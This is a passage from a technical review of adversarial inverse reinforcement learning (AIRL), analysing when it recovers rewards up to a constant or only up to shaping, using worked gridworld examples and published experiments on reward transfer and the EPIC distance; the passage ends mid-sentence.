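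Setting h(X) = 0 gives g(X) = −0.974 and g(Y) = 0.026. This corresponds to c = −1.948, so g minus the true reward is (1 − γ)c = −0.974 in both states.

The same equations show why the discount factor matters. If the user assumes γ = 0.9, the expert's preference for Y gives 0.9[h(Y) − h(X)] = 0.5. The equations still have a solution, but the gap in g is now 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, instead of 1. The classifier fits the data perfectly, so the user can't detect the mistake from the fit.

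### A constant or a shaping term

If g may depend on the action, the four equations no longer determine it. One solution is again the soft advantage, with h = 0. As Kang points out, any other h works too, with

g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s),

where s' is the state that action a leads to. In the two-state example, three choices of h give the following reward terms:

| Shaping term | g: X to X | g: X to Y | g: Y to X | g: Y to Y |
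|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.974 | −0.474 |
| h(X) = 0, h(Y) = 2 | −0.974 | −1.474 | 1.026 | 0.526 |
| h = V* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three rows produce the same score and the same policy. Among them, only the row with h = V* has a g that is state-only, with one value in X and another in Y whatever the action. Any other h with h(Y) − h(X) = 1 also works, and only shifts g by a constant. Requiring g to be state-only therefore determines the correct difference in h between the two states.

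"AIRL recovers the reward" can therefore mean two things. AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if g is state-only and the other assumptions hold, but up to shaping if g depends on state and action, because the g above equals r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with Φ = V* − h. Recovering the reward up to shaping requires only learning the policy, since every reward that explains the policy equals r up to shaping.

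The difference matters for transfer, as the swapped actions in the three-state example showed. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learned reward that depends on state and action must be correct up to a constant, not just up to shaping, to generalise to new dynamics.

### Environments that fail the condition

Cao and colleagues show that, under deterministic dynamics, the decomposability condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, some other state-only reward explains the expert's policy equally well and differs from the true one by more than a constant.

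Cao and colleagues also note that the condition fails exactly when there are two sets of states, S₀ and S₁, such that S₁ is neither empty nor the whole state space, and the agent is in S₁ at one step if and only if it was in S₀ the step before. In the three-state example from Fu and colleagues' appendix, S₀ contains only S, and S₁ contains A and B. Cao and colleagues call "decomposable" an unfortunate name for the condition, since the environments that can be divided like this are the ones that fail it.

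Counting transitions rules out many environments. The graph needs at least n − 1 links to connect n states, and a state with k different next states provides at most k − 1 independent links. The environment therefore needs at least 2n − 1 different transitions. One of Cao and colleagues' examples, which they use for a different result, has three states: A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. It has four transitions but would need five. Only A offers a choice, so the expert's policy determines V*(B) − V*(C) but not how A's value compares with either.

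An environment can also fail the decomposability condition when the agent has several actions to choose from. Gleave and Toyer's example is a grid on which every action moves the agent one cell up, down, left or right. If the cells are coloured like a checkerboard, every move leads to a cell of the other colour, so two cells of different colours never share a predecessor. Suppose the grid also wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the right re-enters on the left. If both sides have an even number of cells, the colours still alternate across the edges. All white cells are then linked to one another, and so are all black cells, but no link joins the two colours.

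The proof now gives a separate constant for each colour. Let Δ be c_W on white cells and c_B on black cells. Step 3 of the proof then gives

error in g on white cells = c_W − γc_B

error in g on black cells = c_B − γc_W

For γ below 1, suitable values of c_W and c_B produce any pair of errors. Subtracting a constant from g can correct the error on one colour but not on both.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and put a goal with reward 1 on a black cell, with reward 0 everywhere else. Taking c_W = 0 and c_B = −1 adds 0.9 to the reward of every white cell and subtracts 1 from every black cell:

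| Cell | True reward | Learned g |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (black) | 1 | 0 |
| Other black cells | 0 | −1 |
| White cells | 0 | 0.9 |

This change does not affect behaviour on the original grid. Starting from a white cell, the extra rewards are 0.9, then −1, then 0.9 again, and with discounting each pair sums to 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Starting from a black cell, the discounted total is −1 on every path. The agent cannot change these totals because it cannot influence which colour comes next.

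Suppose the user retrains an agent on g in a version of the grid where it can also stay put. Under the true reward, an optimal agent walks to the goal and stays there. Under g, it stops on a white cell and receives a reward of 0.9 per step, because staying on the goal gives no reward.

If the expert can also stay put during the demonstrations, a white cell has itself and its black neighbours as possible next states, which links the two colours and forces c_W = c_B. How often the expert stays, compared with how often it moves, shows how much it values a white cell relative to a black one. On this grid, a single cell where the expert can stay is enough. Many ordinary gridworlds satisfy the condition because an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

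Fu and colleagues recommend the same remedy in general, which is to take an environment where every state can be reached from every other and give each state an action that stays there. Each state is then linked to all of its next states, so every route is also a chain of links.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that recovery is impossible in some environments that meet the decomposability condition. It proposes requiring rank(P − I) = |S| − 1 instead, where P is the transition matrix, I the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. Under the assumptions of Theorem C.1, this rank condition cannot replace decomposability. The checkerboard grid satisfies the rank condition because every cell can be reached from every other, but its reward still has two free constants.

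The condition is harder to check in the environments where people use AIRL. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy it. Gleave and Toyer report that they could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as Atari games or the MuJoCo simulated robots, satisfy it.

### States and actions missing from the data

The equations in the proof apply only to transitions in the demonstrations. Kang therefore separates two requirements that the original condition combines: the linked states must form a single group, and every state must occur both as the start of a transition and as the end of one.

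Suppose the agent leaves its starting state at the first step and can never return. No transition ends in that state, so its h appears in the score only as g − h. Adding 5 to both g and h at that state changes no score. The scores therefore don't determine the starting state's reward, which matters if the new environment lets the agent return to it.

AIRL cannot learn the reward of the state where an episode ends. Training does fit h at that state, because h(s') enters the score when the agent arrives. If the expert was heading there for the reward, the evidence for that reward ends up in h, which the user discards.

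Missing actions cause a similar problem. In theory, a soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability, so enough data will contain every feasible transition from the states it visits. But a strong preference can make some transitions extremely rare, and the data then provide little information about how strong the preference is. If Y were worth 20 instead of 1 in the two-state example, the log-odds of choosing Y would be 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the expert would move to X about once in 22,000 steps. A recording of a few thousand steps would probably contain no moves to X, leaving only the equations for moving to Y. Those equations don't determine h(X), so g(X) is undetermined too.

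### True rewards that are not state-only

If the expert's reward depends on its actions, a state-only g may fail to explain its behaviour. Suppose that in the two-state example the expert also loses 0.5 reward whenever it changes state. Solving the soft Bellman equations gives V*(Y) − V*(X) ≈ 1.136. The expert then chooses Y as its next state with probability 0.52 from X and 0.74 from Y.

No state-only reward produces these two probabilities. With a state-only g, the log-odds of choosing Y over X are 0.5[h(Y) − h(X)] from either state, so the probabilities would have to be equal. No choice of g and h makes the score equal log π everywhere, so the theorem does not apply. Cao and colleagues generalise this check. They show that a policy is consistent with some state-only reward exactly when a single value function accounts for all of its log-probability differences. In small environments, a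 user who knows the dynamics can test this before trusting g.

The check is limited because some action-dependent rewards pass it. If the reward is r(s) plus a shaping term, the expert behaves exactly as it would under r(s), and AIRL returns r(s).

In a more useful case of the same kind, the expert receives a reward b(s') for entering s', as in many game environments. Matching the score to the advantage b(s') + γV*(s') − V*(s) gives h = V* + b/γ and g = b/γ, each up to its constant. The learned reward gives b(s)/γ one step later, when the agent acts in the state it has entered, and discounting by γ turns this back into b. The agent's preferences are unchanged, although the values of g are larger than those of the true reward.

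### Training that stops short of the optimum

The last assumption, the exact optimum, requires that the policy match the expert and that g and h be flexible enough to represent r and V* up to their constants. The choice of function class can violate the second requirement. In their continuous control experiments, Fu and colleagues use a linear function for g and a neural network for h, so g cannot represent a reward that is nonlinear in its inputs.

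If the policy has not yet matched the expert, the resulting error goes into g. The best score then still contains the visit-frequency term log[d_E(s)/d_π(s)], which depends only on s. Carrying it through the proof leaves h = V* + c unchanged and gives

g(s) = r(s) + log[d_E(s)/d_π(s)] + (1 − γ)c.

Even a perfect classifier therefore overstates the reward of states that the policy visits too rarely. In the earlier example, where visits differ fourfold, g is too high by 1.39, more than the difference in reward between X and Y. Making g depend only on the state does not prevent this error, because the error is also a function of the state.

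Small errors in the expert's estimated probabilities also change the recovered reward. If the expert moves to Y in 65% of the recorded steps from each state, instead of 62.2%, the log-odds are 0.619 and the recovered reward gap is 0.619/0.5 = 1.24 instead of 1.

In larger environments, these errors can add up along chains of links. If the score differs from log π_E by at most ε on every transition, the errors in h at two states that share a predecessor can differ by up to 2ε/γ, and the errors at states k links apart can differ by up to 2kε/γ. On a walled 20-by-20 grid where the agent can stay put, opposite corners are 19 links apart. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the difference in h between them could be wrong by up to about 2.1.

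The reward term g has a smaller error on such a grid. The score for staying put contains h only as −(1 − γ)h(s), so the error in g between the same two corners is at most 0.1 × 2.1 + 2 × 0.05, or about 0.31. Cao and colleagues similarly note that their own identification results need more than uniqueness when the user estimates the policy and the dynamics from data. The linear equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the inputs do not cause large errors in the solution.

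## Early tests of whether AIRL recovers the reward (2017–2022)

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's rewards in three settings in 2017 and reported that state-only rewards transferred to new dynamics in all three. Two groups later examined rewards from other implementations and found them poor, in one case even though the policy trained alongside them imitated the expert well.

### The original experiments

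The smallest test used randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. The reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 elsewhere, and every episode started in state 1. The test stored the learned functions in tables and computed the policy with soft value iteration, so neither a restrictive function class nor a weak policy optimiser could cause much error.

AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, but it recovered a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. A state-only reward has 16 unknown entries here, fewer than the 48 independent numbers in the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues then drew a new transition matrix and computed a new policy from each learned reward. The state-only reward gave the optimal policy, while the state-action reward gave one only slightly better than choosing actions uniformly at random.

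This test compares the learned reward with the true one state by state, after shifting both to the same mean. The comparison is shown as a heat map, with no numerical measure of the error.

It is unclear whether the recovery theorem covers this success, because the paper describes the dynamics only as "randomly drawn transition matrices". If each action could lead to several next states, the transitions were random and the theorem does not apply, although some such environments still determine a state-only reward. If each action had a single destination, the theorem applies only to matrices that satisfy the decomposability condition. With 64 destinations drawn uniformly from 16 states, there is about a 23% chance that at least one state is not the destination of any action, in which case the condition fails.

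The other two tests used simulated continuous control. In the first, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right at test time. Fu and colleagues learned a reward in the first maze and trained a new policy on it in the second. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which was now blocked. GAIL's policy, moved to the new maze without retraining, scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, the whole-trajectory method, scored −41.8 with a state-only reward and −40.2 with a state-action reward. Restricting the reward to states was therefore not enough when the classifier trained badly.

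In the second task, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run forwards. At test time its two front legs were shrunk and disabled, so it needed a different gait. When retrained on the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The table gives mean returns over five runs.

| Method | Return with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
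| Policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| Policy trained on the state-only GAN-GCL reward | −43.4 |
| Policy trained on the state-action GAN-GCL reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, transferred without retraining | −58.8 |

State-only AIRL closed about half the gap between the transferred GAIL policy and the policy trained on the true reward. This large improvement still falls well short of the "optimal or near-optimal behavior" that Fu and colleagues claim for their transfer tests in general.

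Several choices in these two tasks make the results hard to generalise. The reward term g was linear, which limits the errors it can make and helps if the true reward is close to linear, as a reward for forward speed is when speed is one of the inputs. The results are therefore weak evidence about neural-network versions of g, which later researchers used. The discriminator also reused policy samples from the previous 20 iterations, and the entropy weight was 1 in the maze but 0.1 for the ant, whereas the theorem assumes 1.

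Restricting the reward to states also lowered AIRL's return in the original environments. In the imitation benchmark, the return fell by about half on Half-Cheetah, to 891.9, and by 12% on the unmodified ant, to 1089.3. One possible cause is that rewards for simulated robots often include a penalty on large actions, which a state-only g cannot represent.

### What retraining can show

The maze and ant scores are returns of policies trained on the learned reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this way of evaluating a reward the rollout method and explain how it can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

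A good reward can get a low score because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to optimise it. Fu and colleagues also trained a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm. This shows that the algorithm can learn the task, but a learned reward can be harder to optimise than the true one.

A bad reward can also get a high score. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes to A and the reward looks correct. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Changing the dynamics, as in the maze, catches some of these errors, since a reward tied to the old path fails when a wall blocks that path. But this tests the reward in only one new environment, and only on the transitions the agent makes there.

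### A distance that ignores shaping

When the true reward is known, as it is in a benchmark, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is a poor comparison because shaping can give equivalent rewards very different values. Gleave and colleagues therefore introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which removes shaping before comparing the rewards.

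EPIC starts by replacing each reward R with a canonical version:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

The average is over states S and S' and an action A, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Suppose R gains a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and let m be the average of Φ(S). The four terms of C(R) then change by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s')
- −γm + Φ(s)
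- −γ²m + γm

These changes sum to zero, so rewards that differ only by shaping have the same canonical version.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance. *STARC* (2023) equivalently describes it as half the distance between the two canonical rewards after each is scaled to length 1.

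For a state-only reward r(s), the canonical version simplifies to γ(r(s') − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. The EPIC distance between g and a state-only true reward r therefore depends only on how well the two correlate over the next states in the coverage distribution. If AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant, the distance is zero.

For a state-action reward, the coverage distribution matters more. In the two-state example from the previous section, with γ = 0.5 and rewards of 0 in X and 1 in Y, the soft advantage is −0.974 for the action that leads to X and −0.474 for the action that leads to Y. With states and actions weighted equally, its canonical version is −0.25 for the first action and +0.25 for the second. The canonical true reward is −0.25 for arriving in X and +0.25 for arriving in Y. Whether they agree depends on where the actions lead in the transitions used for the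 comparison:

| Coverage distribution | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original dynamics | 1 | 0 |
| Destination independent of the action | 0 | 0.71 |
| Actions swap destinations | −1 | 1 |

The advantage has zero distance from the true reward on the original transitions, but it gives the wrong policy once the actions swap. In most environments the distance would be above zero even on the original transitions, but here it is zero because X and Y offer the same choice. A direct comparison of rewards therefore covers only the transitions included in it.

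Gleave and colleagues prove a bound with the same limitation. The return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is an upper limit on the ratio of how often an optimal policy makes a transition to how often the coverage distribution includes it. The bound also holds under new dynamics, but no finite K exists if the coverage distribution omits a transition that an optimal policy makes. The bound is also loose, since the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600 at γ = 0.99.

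### AIRL rewards measured in the maze

Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to AIRL in the point-mass maze that Fu and colleagues had used. They gave AIRL 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations and trained it for a million steps. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, in both the original maze and the one with the moved wall, using nine random seeds.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between reward functions, and used it to compare AIRL with two methods that receive information from the true reward, regression on reward values and learning from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The paper also tested "Mirage", a reward designed to fool the distance. Mirage matches the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The coverage distributions, which determine the transitions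 used to compute the distance, came from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between them.

| Reward | Distance: random | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
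| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The state-only AIRL distances correspond to correlations with the true reward of about 0.35, 0.46 and 0.67. The state-only reward therefore contained some information about the true reward, but the two were far from equal up to a constant. For the state-action version, the correlations are negative, about −0.20, −0.73 and −0.60. The state-only restriction helped, as the theory predicts, but did not produce a usable reward.

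Shaping cannot explain these failures, because both AIRL rewards gave poor policies even in the original maze, where a perfectly learned soft advantage would have reproduced the expert. But the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.43 (state-only) and −5.05 (state-action), about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Good imitation is therefore no evidence that the learned reward is good. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions made by the final AIRL policy but wrong on those that a new policy makes while it is still learning. Fu and colleagues reused older samples to try to reduce this problem.

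The experiment wasn't designed to rank reward learning methods, and its set-up favoured AIRL in one respect and disadvantaged it in others. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL with five seeds and kept the one with the highest true return, but they left its settings near their defaults while tuning the two competing methods. They also used a neural network with two hidden layers for g instead of a linear function, and a different policy optimiser. The results contradict any general claim that AIRL recovers the reward in this maze, but they don't show that the 2017 result was wrong for its own settings.

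The table also shows the limits of both kinds of evidence. In the maze with the moved wall, the reward learned from comparisons led to a better policy than the true reward did, so a gap of 1.5 in return can come from policy training alone. Mirage's distance from the true reward was almost zero under random or expert coverage, yet agents trained on it did as badly as those trained on the state-action AIRL reward. Only the mixture included the misleading state often enough to reveal the problem.

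*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also objects that EPIC's averages include transitions that cannot occur, so they rely on values of the learned reward far from its training data, where it may be inaccurate. This matters less for a state-only g, which ignores the action and next state, so an impossible transition between two familiar states only requires evaluating g at a familiar state. The objection is stronger for the state-action distances, because drawing states and actions independently creates pairs that the expert and the learner may never have tried.

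### Results from other implementations

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) had difficulty getting AIRL to imitate the expert at all in *f-IRL*. They wrote their own state-only version, with neural networks for g and h, and optimised the policy with soft actor-critic, an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning algorithm. With one expert trajectory, the policy earned 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and at most 1% on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Results were the same with 4 or 16 trajectories. Ni and colleagues report that extensive tuning did not help and cite two other papers with similar findings.

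They then trained a new policy from scratch on AIRL's HalfCheetah reward, and it earned −3% of the expert's return. A policy trained on the reward from their version of maximum entropy IRL earned 96%. Because their AIRL policy had not matched the expert, the reward learned with it was never near the exact optimum. These results are evidence of how hard AIRL is to train, not of what reward it would learn if training succeeded. The original benchmark had also supplied 50 demonstrations.

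The same paper repeats the disabled-ant test, but Ni and colleagues copied its AIRL score of 130.3 from Fu and colleagues and say that their own AIRL run could not match it, so the score is not a replication. They also list −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy, which is the original paper's maze score; its ant score was −58.8. Their new measurements were 145.5 for maximum entropy IRL and 141.1 for f-IRL, which learns a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. Both methods learned state-only rewards without a separate shaping term and did about as well as AIRL. This suggests that restricting the reward to states may account for much of the transfer in this test, though the policy optimiser and demonstrations also differed.

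Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) checked implementations more systematically with *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks. They ran the code released by Fu and a version from the open-source library that Gleave and colleagues had used, with 15 seeds per task and no tuning. The scores are returns of the learned policy, which don't measure the reward directly.

The two implementations could give very different results. On a parabola-tracing task, the library version performed almost as well as the expert, while Fu's code did worse than random actions. On a navigation task with random goals, Fu's code did better than the library's state-action version. A poor result from one implementation is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm.

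One of the tasks does test what kind of reward was learned. The agent moves left or right twice through a branching tree and ends at one of four leaves. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice to reach the best leaf, worth +2. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where left leads to +1 and right to −1. Methods with state-action rewards did worse than random, which Freire and colleagues attribute to rewards that favour "right" because the expert always chose it. State-only AIRL avoided this preference but did only about as well as random, since the demonstrations contained no information about the left branch.

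Another task has random transitions and offers the same choice between a risky shortcut and a safe route as Gleave and Toyer's example. Maximum entropy IRL did badly on it, as expected, but AIRL avoided that error because it classifies single transitions. The result shows that AIRL can imitate an expert in at least one environment with random transitions, but the test did not measure whether g matched the reward.

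### Rewards at the end of an episode

How an implementation handles the end of an episode can also distort these tests. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that AIRL implicitly assigns zero reward to every step after an episode ends. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's transitions from the expert's, so the policy's reward log D − log(1 − D) tends to be negative. Ending the episode stops these negative rewards, so the agent may learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

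The unknown constant in g causes a similar problem for anyone who retrains an agent on g. In the two-state example, c = 0 gives a reward of 0 in X and 1 in Y, and an agent that maximises this reward never chooses to end the episode. With c = −3, the rewards are −1.5 and −0.5, and the agent ends the episode as soon as it can.

Kostrikov and colleagues propose adding a state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and learning a reward for it too. If the demonstrations link this state to the others, the same constant applies before and after the end. With c = −3, the end state has a reward of −1.5 per step, or −3 in total, and the agent again prefers to stay in Y. This works only if a user who retrains on g keeps the end state's reward.

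Episode-end bias can also make a bad reward look good. Freire and colleagues built two tasks in which the agent can end the episode early. Every step gives a reward of +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. One GAIL implementation matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second, while another succeeded only in the second. The first implementation succeeded because of a built-in bias towards long episodes, and the other because of a bias towards short ones.

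The same bias might explain part of the result in *f-IRL*. Episodes can end early in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and AIRL failed almost completely on all three. It made progress only on HalfCheetah, where episodes always run for the full length. Ni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

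## Why the score cannot match the advantage when transitions are random (2017–2022)

In a deterministic environment, the score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) can equal the soft advantage on every transition, and the recovery theorem depends on this equality. Fu and colleagues discuss random transitions in one sentence, where they suggest viewing the score as "a single-sample estimate" of A*(s,a).

Suppose g is the true state-only reward and h is V*. If an action can lead to several next states, each of them gives a different score. The average of these scores is r(s) + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s), which is the advantage A*(s,a). The score of a single transition is therefore too high when the next state's value is above its expected value, and too low when it is below.

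At the exact optimum, the AIRL discriminator outputs 1/2 on every transition the expert makes. This requires f = log π_E(a|s) for every next state the agent reaches, not just on average. Kang points out that the score generally depends on which next state the agent reaches, whereas the soft advantage does not.

### Two actions that can reach the same state

Gleave and Toyer made the objection precise in 2022. With a state-only g, the score depends only on s and s'. Suppose actions a and b can both lead from s to s', and the expert prefers a. Then A*(s,a) is larger than A*(s,b), so the score cannot equal both. A larger neural network for g or h does not help. The action enters the discriminator only through the probability the policy assigns to it, which is a known number.

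At an exact optimum, D = 1/2 on both (s,a,s') and (s,b,s'). Then exp f(s,s') equals both π_E(a|s) and π_E(b|s), so the expert must take a and b equally often. If b shares another possible next state with a third action c, the expert must take all three equally often.

The gambling example from the first section fails this test. "Safe" always leads to B and "gamble" leads to B half the time, so f(A,B) would have to be −1.24 for one action and −0.34 for the other.

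A more typical case is a slippery grid, where each move has a small chance of sending the agent in a random direction. Every action can then reach every neighbouring cell. An exact optimum exists only if the expert chooses all directions equally often in every cell, in which case its behaviour reveals no preferences. A slip probability of one in a million rules out an exact optimum just as 10% does, but it causes a much smaller error.

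Deterministic environments avoid the conflict because two actions that lead to the same next state have the same advantage when the reward is state-only. An action-dependent g also avoids it, since setting g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) and h = 0 gives D = 1/2 on every transition under any dynamics. Random transitions therefore do not prevent AIRL from imitating an expert, but this g is the entangled advantage, which transfers badly. Restricting g to the state makes transfer possible but creates the realizability gap.

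The objection is relevant to Fu and colleagues' 16-state test, whose dynamics may have been random. If every action could lead to every state, no exact optimum existed unless the expert chose all actions with equal probability, and the match they reported between the learned and true rewards must have been approximate.

### How large the error can be

Neither Fu and colleagues nor Gleave and Toyer give a numerical example, so this one is a new calculation. From a starting state s₀, action a leads to state G with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. Action b reverses these probabilities. G and B each have a single action, which keeps the agent in the same state. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward is 0.1925 per step in G and 0 elsewhere.

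The values are V*(G) = 0.1925/0.1 = 1.925 and V*(B) = 0. The two actions in s₀ differ in value by 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.925 = 1.386, or log 4, so the expert takes a with probability 0.8. For a policy equal to the expert's, the table compares two candidate scores to the log-probabilities that the score has to match.

| Move from s₀ | Share of the expert's moves | log π_E | Score with true r and V* | D | Best-fitting score | D |
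|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, to G | 72% | −0.223 | −0.050 | 0.54 | −0.256 | 0.49 |
| b, to G | 2% | −1.609 | −0.050 | 0.83 | −0.256 | 0.79 |
| a, to B | 8% | −0.223 | −1.782 | 0.17 | −1.201 | 0.27 |
| b, to B | 18% | −1.609 | −1.782 | 0.46 | −1.201 | 0.60 |

With the true reward and value function, the scores average to the advantage, as the single-sample remark implies. For action a, the average is 0.9 × (−0.050) + 0.1 × (−1.782) = −0.223. But the scores for individual transitions differ from this average, so D ranges from 0.17 to 0.83 when it should be 1/2 everywhere.

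The best-fitting score minimises the classification loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives one condition for each next state, which is that D must average 1/2 over the expert's moves to that state. For G the condition is

0.72 D(a,G) + 0.02 D(b,G) = 0.37,

and its solution is f(s₀,G) ≈ −0.256. The corresponding condition for B gives f(s₀,B) ≈ −1.201.

On moves from s₀, the average loss summed over the two classes is 1.449 for the true reward and value function and 1.421 for the best-fitting score, so fitting the classifier moves g and h away from the truth. A classifier that always outputs 1/2 would have a lower loss than either, at log 4, or 1.386. An ordinary classifier can achieve this by ignoring its input, but the AIRL classifier cannot, because its formula includes π(a|s).

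The best-fitting score also implies the wrong reward. In G and B the expert has only one action, so the score there is log 1 = 0, which gives g(G) = 0.1h(G) and g(B) = 0.1h(B). The two scores in s₀ differ by 0.945, which must equal 0.9[h(G) − h(B)]. Hence h(G) − h(B) = 1.05, and the reward gap g(G) − g(B) is 0.105 instead of 0.1925. (No transition ends in s₀, so g(s₀) is undetermined, but it doesn't affect the choice between a and b.)

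### Why the fitted gap is too small

When the policy matches the expert, the loss on a transition is approximately log 4 + (f − log π_E)²/4 for small errors. Fitting f is then close to a least-squares problem, and the best f(s,s') is close to the average of log π_E over the expert's moves from s to s'. In the example, action a precedes 97% of arrivals in G and 31% of arrivals in B. Averaging over both actions therefore raises the score for B towards log π_E for action a. The least-squares values are −0.261 for G and −1.183 for B, close to the exact values.

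Kang describes the same bias in a different IRL loss, the squared error in the soft Bellman equation. Using a single observed next state instead of the average over next states raises the expected squared error by γ² times the variance of the next state's value. More data does not remove this term, because it is part of the loss itself. In AIRL, the true split has a similar variance penalty, which the classifier can reduce by making the values in h more alike.

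The size of the error depends on how often an action has its usual result. The next table keeps the expert at 80% and adjusts the true reward to match.

| Chance of an action's usual result | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap | Best policy for the fitted score takes a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.154 | 0.154 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.157 | 0.148 | 79% |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.105 | 68% |
| 75% | 0.308 | 0.055 | 56% |

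The fitted gap is only 6% too small when the unusual result has a 1% chance, but 82% too small when the chance is 25%.

### Where training might settle

The last column of the table matters for training because AIRL next improves the policy on the reward f − log π, which amounts to maximising f plus entropy. In the 90% case, the log-odds of a under the best policy for the fitted score are 0.8 × 0.945 = 0.756, so that policy takes a with probability 0.68. The policy would therefore move away from the expert it had just matched. The matched point is thus not an equilibrium here, although it is one under deterministic dynamics.

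This does not show where training settles. As soon as the policy takes action a less than 80% of the time, it reaches G less often than the expert. The best classifier then raises the score for staying in G, through the visit-frequency term described earlier, which pushes the policy to take action a more often.

Solving both players' conditions together gives a point where the policy takes a with probability 0.783 and the reward gap is 0.178, about 8% too small. At this point the policy reaches G in 72.6% of episodes and the expert in 74%, and this slight mismatch offsets most of the shortfall in g. In a deterministic environment the term from this mismatch is an error in the reward, but with random transitions it happens to cancel most of another error.

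The calculation assumes exact best responses and unlimited data. Actual training takes partial steps, and Fu and colleagues also reuse samples from earlier policies, so it may not reach the point calculated here. Losing the exact optimum does not by itself imply a large error in the learned reward.

### What shaping invariance still guarantees

Potential shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under random transitions, as derived in the first section and also proved by Gleave and Toyer. The AIRL score is g shaped by h, so for every h, any policy that is soft-optimal for f is also soft-optimal for g. In the example, the fitted reward gap of 0.105 makes the values of G and B differ by 1.05, and an agent trained on g alone takes a with probability 0.68, just as an agent trained on f does.

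If training ends with a policy that reproduces the expert and is soft-optimal for f, then g explains the expert's behaviour in the original environment, even if D is not 1/2 everywhere and h is not V*. Whether g is the only state-only reward that does so depends on the dynamics.

The risky shortcut from the first section, which Gleave and Toyer call RiskyPath, shows how little this guarantee can mean for transfer. From the start state, an agent can take a detour that always reaches a goal in two steps, or a shortcut that reaches either the goal or a bad state (the pit), with probability 1/2 each. For this calculation, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the agent stays forever in whichever state it reaches, with a reward of 0.1 per step in the goal and −0.1 in the pit. The detour is then worth 0.81 and the shortcut 0, so the expert takes the detour 69% of the time.

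The two actions at the start share no next state, so Gleave and Toyer's objection does not apply, and an exact optimum exists. But it requires the score for the shortcut to be the same whether the agent lands in the goal or the pit, and that forces h(goal) = h(pit). With both set to zero, the solution is:

| State | True reward | V* | Learned g | Learned h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
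| Goal | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pit | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The discriminator outputs 1/2 on every transition, and an agent trained on g takes the detour 69% of the time, as the expert does. But g gives the goal and the pit the same reward and accounts for the expert's preference by rewarding the detour itself.

If someone repairs the shortcut so that it always reaches the goal, an agent with the true reward takes it 52% of the time, but an agent trained on g still takes it only 31%. Freire and colleagues' test on a similar choice measured only the policy's returns, so it would not have exposed a reward like g.

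### Risk-seeking in trajectory models

Gleave and Toyer use RiskyPath, which they simplified from Ziebart's thesis, to show why models that weight whole trajectories seek risk. Their version gives the goal a reward of 1 and the bad state a reward of −100. A trajectory's weight, exp(return) times its transition probabilities, is the same as

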